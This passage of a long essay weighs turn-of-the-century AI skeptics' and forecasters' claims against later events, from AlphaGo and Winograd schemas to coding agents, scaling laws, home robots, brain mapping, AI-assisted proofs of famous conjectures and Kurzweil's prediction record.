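AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, combined learning with search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A "policy network", which selects moves, first learned to predict the moves of strong players from about 30 million positions, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A "value network" learned from the results of such games to estimate who would win from a given position.

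AlphaGo still looked ahead, but spent most of its time on moves that the policy network rated highly. If a network narrows 250 legal moves to the ten best, a program that looks six moves ahead must consider

10⁶ = 1 million positions instead of 250⁶ ≈ 240 trillion.

In its first match against a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Holland was right that faster search would not be enough, but the solution did not require a theory of how strong players judge a position.

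A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only from the rules and games against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. As in backgammon, though, the rules determine who has won, so the program could score its own games.

### Tests of common sense

Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators is an example of a Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using these schemas as a test of common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so Levesque hoped that a program would need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to get both right.

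For several years programs did hardly better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where guessing would score about 50 percent. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1 percent on a set of 285 examples in 2018, and the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1 percent in 2019 after extra training. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) called their history of the test *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

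A program that passes the Winograd schema test may still lack common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares it to the Turing test, because a program can exploit weaknesses in both without human-level intelligence. In some schemas, one of the two answers appears more often near the key word in ordinary text. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore built WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 similar problems, and filtered out many that could be solved using such associations. The best system's score fell to 79 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande. It also scored 95 percent, the same as people, on HellaSwag, another 2019 test, which asks what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene.

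Tests of this kind no longer distinguish the leading models, and developers have largely moved on to harder ones. Chatbots easily answer questions of the sort that Cyc failed in 1994, such as whether bread is a drink. Some of the early scores came from shortcuts, but shortcuts can't explain how one program copes with whatever millions of users ask. Dreyfus was right that people would fail to write common sense down as rules. His doubt that networks would generalise well enough to acquire it has held up much less well, at least for common sense that people can express in words.

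### Programs that write programs

Lanier saw no evidence that anyone could write a program able to write better programs. Engineers now have coding agents, language models that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. The brittleness of software, which Lanier complained about, helps these agents because faulty code often fails at once with an error message showing where. Developers can also train models on millions of programming problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, which it can't do for problems such as choosing a suitable gift.

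In 2025 the research group METR measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kurzweil had thought programmers' productivity doubled only every six years. By late 2026 agents often completed tasks that would take a programmer a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

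Agents can also use code to do other work, such as controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of every model designed for robots. They steer a robot by writing programs. Among 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests usually controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings).

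This answers Lanier's claim that nobody would know how to make such a program. It does not show how far the process can go, because designing a better model requires not only writing most of a laboratory's code but also deciding which experiments to run and finding the computing power to run them.

### Was it only faster hardware?

Moravec had argued that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and events partly support him. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He called this "the bitter lesson" of AI research and cited chess, Go, speech and vision as examples.

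Rodney Brooks replied in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that these systems still rely on human knowledge, because engineers prepare the data before any learning starts. Speech programs cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed. Vision programs often use convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start by breaking text into pieces, using a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces for English, and GPT-3 turned each piece into a list of 12,288 numbers.

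Brooks is right that people had to invent a good deal. Language models also depend on the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the one it is working on. But some built-in knowledge has proved unnecessary. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut images into small squares and gave them to a transformer without convolution. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on relatively few images, and as well or better when trained on hundreds of millions.

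Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is faster than Moore's law, so software in this field improved at least as quickly as hardware, contrary to Lanier's rule. Even so, by their estimate, bigger training runs contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did. Holland and McCarthy were right that faster computers would not be enough without new ideas, but the new ideas were methods whose success their inventors could not fully explain.

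### Odd failures and old software

Neural networks are less brittle than ordinary programs, as Kurzweil had argued, but they can fail in ways that no person would. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program, which amateurs could beat easily, won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, then learned the program's method of slowly surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones and used it to win 14 of 15 games. In 2024 researchers tested three defences, and new attacks beat all of them.

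Robots have a more ordinary version of this problem. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that a robot trained to handle a sock might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. This resembles Dreyfus's story of the network that learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without an error only

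0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent of the time.

Agents that check their own work do better than this, which is one reason that programming suits them.

Ordinary software has remained about as brittle as Lanier said. In November 2026, Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's payments and Apple's App Store all failed within a week. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft traced part of its trouble to a hidden defect in a fix it had begun installing that summer. The company said AI had not caused the outage, and no evidence linked the failures.

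AI played an indirect part in at least one of them. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world, and organisations rushed to fix the flaws before criminals could use them. The US director of national intelligence said an internal network at the National Security Agency went down because some systems failed to restart after this patching. This fits Lanier's explanation of why old code is hard to change. He did not foresee that programs would become good at finding flaws, which can add to the work of people who repair old systems, at least for a time.

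### Robots in the home

Machines have found it much harder to learn the common sense that people express through their hands. Brooks argued in his 2025 essay that companies such as Figure and Tesla were collecting the wrong data, because they trained humanoid robots largely on videos of people doing chores, and video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Engineers had recorded sounds and pictures for decades before machines learned from them, but nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.

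Brooks cited an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The experiment shows that touch is very useful, but the woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the forces she could feel elsewhere.

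Brooks also cited his colleague Holson, whose *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) had just set out 15 household challenges, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. Holson thought generally useful robots would need new techniques. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the challenges using cameras alone. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the bread giving way under the knife, and the network apparently learns to judge the force from that. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by sight, and cut his minimum estimate for home robots from 15 years to six.

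These demonstrations did not show reliable skills. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported an average success rate of 52 percent, with less than nine hours of data collected for most tasks. In September 2026 Figure tested robots in 30 homes they had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed 56 percent of the trials. Figure counted a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task. If a task has ten independent steps, a robot that completes it 56 percent of the time gets each step right about 94 percent of the time. To complete it 99 percent of the time, the robot would have to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time.

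Specialised robots are closer to this standard. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, succeeding 99.5 percent of the time at 68 percent of a person's speed. The machine is not a humanoid and only folds towels, which takes little sense of touch, so it does not contradict Brooks. It better fits Kelly's expectation of many specialised machines.

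Humanoids are on sale too, but shipment figures are weak evidence of their dexterity. HumanoidMegaHub, a trade site, reported an estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Neo, a home robot, needs a person in a virtual-reality headset to control it for some chores. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) described a San Francisco trial in which households could hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it would have to work about 1,700 hours to pay for itself, even if it cost nothing to run.

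The general-purpose language models that top Playground's ranking are slow and expensive. On a test with real robots, the best one fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. But these models have improved very quickly. On five older tests, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months.

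Brooks's forecast runs to 2035 or later, so it could still prove correct. His argument for it is weaker than it was, because robots have learned, without touch sensing, several tasks that roboticists thought required it. Reliability in unfamiliar homes now looks like a bigger obstacle than the lack of touch.

### Are scaling laws the theory Holland wanted?

Holland distrusted thirty-year forecasts that had no strong theory behind them. The nearest thing in AI is a set of scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

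L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The researchers measured the constants E, A and B. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict another person's words perfectly. Multiplying N by ten reduces the second term to 46 percent of its former size, and multiplying D by ten reduces the third to 52 percent.

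The formula was based on models with at most 16 billion weights, but the results implied that a 70-billion-weight model could beat Gopher, an existing model four times its size, if it used the same computing power to learn from more text. The researchers tested this by building one, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. Moore's law was never so easy to check, since nobody could run a controlled experiment on the semiconductor industry.

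But the exponents are measured rather than derived from an agreed theory of how networks learn. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, the exponent for text changed from 0.28 to 0.37. Better methods or different data can also change the constants. The formula predicts only an average error, not how small that error must be before a model can write a working program or understand a joke.

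So scaling laws are not the strong theory Holland asked for, because someone extending one knows only that it has held so far, not why it holds or what could make it fail. They are more like Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which gave useful predictions for most of a century before Newton explained them. Scaling laws can justify spending money on a larger model, but not a confident forecast of what AI will do thirty years later. Still, scientists got a long way with good measurements, though Holland had expected them not to get far without much better theory.

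### Borrowed bodies

Language models use everyday knowledge without having bodies. Brooks admitted in his essay that he too was surprised that they worked without the direct experience of the world that "everyone had expected" them to need. Text supplies much of the culture that Dreyfus thought a machine would need, so it is hard to tell whether the models' success shows that a body is unnecessary or depends on the experience of people who have one.

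People with bodies wrote nearly all of the text. A model can connect noses with shop windows because many people have pressed their noses against glass and some of them mentioned it. Even knowledge of the senses gets into text this way. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arranged the names of colours somewhat as people see them, with similar colours closer together. A language model is a more extreme case than Madeleine, the blind woman whom Dreyfus's opponents cited, since it lacks even the body she had. (Many recent models also learn from pictures and video, but people made most of those as well.)

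If the models rely on people's experience, they should do badly where people rarely write it down, and this is roughly what happened. Physical Intelligence pointed out that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because readers already know how and writers couldn't explain it. When the company trained a model that had learned from text and images but not from robots, it failed at all the household tasks. Playground found that language models now control robots better than dedicated robot models do, but people's written experience may not fully explain this. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than its coding scores predicted, with about nine times the expected odds of beating a rival system. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train such models specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this.

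Machines can also learn more directly from people's physical experience. Figure's robots completed 56 percent of their trials with the company's data on human behaviour and 9 percent without it. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that recordings of people helped a robot only after its model had learned from enough varied robot data, so learning from people seems to require some experience with robot bodies first.

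The evidence suggests that a machine can acquire the common sense people put into words without a body of its own, so Dreyfus was wrong to require one. But language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so their success doesn't show that a mind could have developed this knowledge if nobody had ever had a body. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples in Go, where the rules determine who wins, but nobody has done the same for everyday life.

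## Does intelligence depend on something special in the brain?

Engineers built language models without copying the brain. Around 2000, many skeptics would have expected this to hold machines back. Michael Denton believed that a mind depends on the brain's detailed biology, and Roger Penrose believed that it depends on a physical process that no computation can imitate. If either was right, machines would fall short until engineers reproduced that biology or process. The evidence on both points is now much better.

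### Maps of brains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 2000 the only nearly complete connectome was that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections. Researchers published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain in 2024. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, after recording the activity of many neurons there while the mouse was alive.

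A human brain takes up about 1.4 million cubic millimetres and, on Kurzweil's figures, has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. At the level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop wanted, with one byte for each block of tissue, a scan takes up

8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 800 terabytes, for a cubic millimetre, and

about 10²¹ bytes, or a billion terabytes, for a human brain.

Cost is an equally large obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the worm and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion. The real figure would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, so people spend longer correcting the computer's mistakes in tracing them.

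The price per neuron of mapping a brain fell 165-fold between the worm's diagram of 1986 and 2025, halving about every five years. Kurzweil had said that the cost-effectiveness of brain scanning was doubling every year. A human connectome for $1 billion requires another 10,000-fold fall, which would take 13 years at Kurzweil's rate and about 70 at the historical one. Kurzweil expected brain maps to help people build AI, but so far more of the help has gone in the other direction. AI programs now do much of the work of tracing neurons from slice to slice, so the historical average may understate the current pace.

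### From a map to a working brain

By 2000, research on the worm had already shown that a wiring diagram is not enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. Modellers have made some progress since. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combine the worm's wiring diagram with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. One graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. Researchers have used large clusters of these processors to run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons.

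The more serious shortage is of data about what the neurons do. Modellers need recordings to supply what a wiring diagram leaves out, preferably from the same animal whose brain they map. Between 2008 and 2025 the effective amount of data that researchers could record from neurons grew about a hundredfold. If it had doubled every year, it would have grown

2¹⁷ ≈ 130,000-fold.

No method could yet record every pulse from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

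Researchers also do not know which details a faithful model requires. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, particular proteins, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Most models still leave out those chemicals. Thomas Ray's doubts about chemistry and Anthony Bell's about levels therefore remain unresolved. The report proposes collecting every kind of data from the same worm, fish or fly, and experimenting to find out which details the model needs.

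In 2001 Kurzweil called thirty years a conservative estimate for producing detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions. Twenty-five years later, researchers still lack a complete, validated model of a worm. Kurzweil's target was easier in one respect, because his models could leave out details that didn't affect a region's processing. But identifying those details also requires recordings, which are scarce.

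Kurzweil could reasonably blame the slow progress on a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in neighbouring fields. With more money and staff, the work might have gone much faster. But his forecast assumed that society would do the work, just as the forecasts of 4,000 nuclear plants assumed that society would build them.

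### Intelligence without a copy

The skeptics were right that copying the brain would be slow, but AI did not have to wait for it. Programs learned from examples and practice to converse, write software and prove theorems. Their artificial neurons are far simpler than the real ones that Koch and Segev described. Neuroscience contributed a few ideas, such as the design of early vision networks, but these abilities did not require Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer several hundred brain regions. They came mostly from the self-organizing methods that he wanted to combine with that plan.

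The biological objection now applies to far fewer abilities. Someone may still suspect that the brain's chemistry is necessary for those that machines lack, such as learning an unfamiliar chore reliably after one or two attempts. Nobody can rule that out in advance, but people could have said the same about conversation in 2000, and they would have been wrong.

Uploading still requires the brain research. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary may closely imitate the writer's style and opinions. If you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A faithful emulation would retrieve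 the memory or report that there was none.

### Three proofs from 2026

Penrose's objection concerned mathematics, where AI made major progress in 2026. Much of the new work uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) dates Lean to 2013. Lean's logic is a formal system, so a fairly small program called a kernel can check every step of a proof with no understanding of the mathematics.

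The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can do this if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI wrote out the whole result in Lean.

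Credit for the proof is in dispute. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, on a line of research that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it harder to tell how much of the central idea came from the machine. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used heavy help from AI to produce a stronger result that needs no outside force.

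In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, which is now called the Riemann hypothesis. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard smooth formula overestimates this by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that size can't exceed about 1.1 million, and a similar limit holds for every larger number.

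In August 2026 Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it found a related result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found together.

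The proof descends from an older method for counting the solutions of certain equations. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, and a zero at which the curve touches the axis very flatly counts several times. If each of N solutions is a zero that counts m times, then

N ≤ d ÷ m.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros each count ten times has at most 100 distinct zeros. Mathematicians test how many times a zero counts by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude toward the right comparison. Claude then proposed a long chain of operations, each imitating one extra count, and suggested how long the chain should be. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

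The result came as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof within a day. They confirmed that the library's existing statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted every step. Checking the statement matters because a flawless proof of a slightly different claim would not prove the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own tests and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separately written kernel found no errors.

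**VP ≠ VNP.** This problem compares two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc, and

permanent = ad + bc.

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of an enormous number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that need only about n³ steps for an n × n table. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that additions and multiplications alone offer no comparable shortcut for the permanent.

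Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, gives the bounds. Leaving out constants, Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least

n^((log n)^(1/3)) steps,

and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound with a fourth root in place of the cube root. These exponents eventually exceed any fixed number, so no fixed power of n is enough. They grow very slowly, though, and for n = 1 million the cube root is only 2.4. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so there is still a wide gap between what is necessary and what is known to suffice. The theorem leaves out arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, since plus and minus are then the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

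### What the proofs mean for Penrose

Penrose thought mathematicians rely on understanding. Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, a profile from the 1990s, describes his view that understanding depends on consciousness and that computers cannot imitate it. On this view, one would not expect a computer to do original mathematics of the highest quality.

In principle, a computer could always have found any theorem that has a formal proof, by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are

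50¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷⁰ strings

that are only 100 symbols long, about as much as fits on one or two lines. Blind search could never have reached the proofs of 2026. Something had to tell the promising steps from the hopeless ones, and this is the job that Penrose gave to non-computable insight. In these cases a program running on ordinary chips did a large part of it.

A defender of Penrose could answer that the insight came from people. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that AI could not have produced the proof alone and that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. That is a fair description of the Riemann proof, but it fits other results much less well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between that proof and the 377 results that OpenAI released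 in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The models also learned mathematics from human writing, but so do mathematicians, and nobody considers mathematicians unoriginal for that reason.

The new proofs do not affect Penrose's logical argument. He argued from Gödel's theorem that no formal system that people can know to be sound captures all their mathematical reasoning. The new theorems all follow from Lean's axioms, and Gödel never suggested that a machine would have trouble with such theorems. If Lean's system is consistent, it has a Gödel statement that Lean cannot prove, however good the models become. Neither more proofs of famous theorems nor repeated failures to prove them would settle whether Penrose was right. His argument depends on people being able to know that their own reasoning is sound, which Chalmers and McDermott denied.

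The way people checked the Riemann proof illustrates that dispute. Some worried that Lean's logic might contain a flaw. Gödel's second theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency, so the certifiers also used two checkers that come with a proof, based on set theory, that they never accept a false result. Set theory cannot prove its own consistency either, but mathematicians trust it because it is natural and because a century of use has turned up no contradiction. That is an excellent reason for confidence, and a computer could have it too, but it falls short of the unassailable knowledge that Penrose's argument needs.

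The models' own reasoning is far from sound, and Lean rejects the steps that don't work. Moravec had compared human intuition to the inaccurate diagrams that guided Gelernter's geometry program. If he was right, Gödel's theorem applies to the checker and implies very little about whatever produces the guesses.

### Does a proof without understanding count?

Some writers now look for Penrose's "understanding" in what the proofs lack. An essay by ejhong, *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, suggests several candidates, including sensing that a theorem is true before having an argument for it, recognising which problems matter, and distinguishing a proof that explains why a theorem is true from one that only shows that it is true.

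The Riemann proof explained little when it appeared. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but he later called this a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as about 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs therefore do not qualify.

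They are right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but their definition makes the machine's achievement depend on what happens afterwards. Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI models, though it still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. If somebody completes a readable version, the proof will qualify, even though the program that found it will have done nothing new. The program may also help write the explanation. So the complaint is about the first version of one proof and does not identify anything that computers cannot do.

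Choosing problems is a better candidate. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he chose the simpler setting that led to the proof. The three results described here all answered questions that people had asked long before, so they are good evidence that machines can solve important problems but much weaker evidence that machines can tell which new problems are important. This is still a question of capability, and future work can settle it by testing whether mathematicians take up the questions that machines propose.

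Closer to Truth's *Roger Penrose and Me* describes Penrose's view that consciousness cannot be computational. In an interview quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, he said that accommodating consciousness would take "a major revolution in our understanding of the physical world". A program could prove every theorem in the library without experiencing anything, so its success would not disprove his claim about consciousness.

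Penrose looked for non-computable physics in the brain because he thought mathematicians could do something that no computer could. When computers prove the same hard theorems by ordinary arithmetic, people's ability to prove them is no longer evidence of some exotic process in their neurons. People may still use such a process, but the case for it has to rest on the disputed premises about soundness or on experiments in physics.

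## How soon: forecasts and doubts against the calendar

Forecasters in 1999 put dates on their predictions, and many of those dates have passed. Their timing is therefore easier to check than claims about consciousness or Penrose's logical argument, but people who scored the same predictions by Kurzweil have differed widely on how many came true.

### Kurzweil's record

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He split them into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong (2013) reports in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* that 18 people offered to help and nine did, producing 531 ratings. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years by having the volunteers compare each statement with the world of 2011. They gave vague statements no benefit of the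 doubt, but accepted obvious ones as true. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the statements separately.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Kurzweil had already assessed his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), where he counted 147 and judged three of them wrong.

| Who scored | Year predicted | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
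|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves as fulfilling this. He also argued that his predictions were by decade, so one could be "essentially correct" even if the technology was still a few years away. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction, and a jeweller who had prepared for computerised necklaces would not have.

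Scores also depend on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, with local roads still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the only interesting part of the forecast was wrong. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, gave him 10 to 20 percent on a sample that Armstrong had scored at about half.

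The statements also tend to be right or wrong together. Armstrong's volunteers unanimously judged five of the 2019 statements false, and all five were about lifelike three-dimensional calls or simulated touch, so Kurzweil's one mistake about virtual reality produced five false statements. He was luckier with remote teaching and remote meetings, which he expected to be the norm by 2019. They became the norm a few months later because of a pandemic.

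Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. Even 30 percent accuracy is respectable for predictions this specific, though nobody has a good baseline. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 percent accurate and found the futurist John Naisbitt's too vague to score.

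A reader who looked over the 2019 predictions noticed that Kurzweil had done worst on hardware and biology and better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. This is nearly the reverse of what Lanier expected, since he had accepted the hardware forecast and doubted the software. Kurzweil's most important hardware number was also late. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, he says that a recent Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys

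1,000 × 5 × 10¹¹ = 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

That is a fortieth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ he had predicted for about 2020. From his figure for 1997, it is about 19 doublings in 28 years, or one every eighteen months instead of every year. AI companies made up the difference by buying enormous numbers of chips.

### Moravec's robots and Vinge's window

Moravec's forecast has held up better because he used a smaller estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ instructions per second. At the price Kurzweil quoted, that much computing power cost about $200 (if one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction), so home computers reached that level well before Moravec's deadline of 2030.

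He expected robots that could vacuum and take out the garbage by about 2010. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling a robot vacuum cleaner in 2002, but in 2010 no robot on the market could also take out the garbage, and household robots were still unreliable in 2026.

Moravec also got the order wrong. He predicted that robots would progress from the intelligence of a lizard to that of a mouse and then a monkey, and would reason like people only around 2040. But computers proved famous theorems while robots were still learning to make beds, which fits Moravec's paradox much better than his timetable.

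Vinge, who died in 2024, had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. AI already surpasses nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but Vinge's prediction requires a machine that could take over research in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. But jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027. Vinge's range of dates no longer looks eccentric, although this newer forecast can't confirm it.

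### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor had founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

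The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much more demanding than those of any published experiment:

1. Three judges each chat by text with the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

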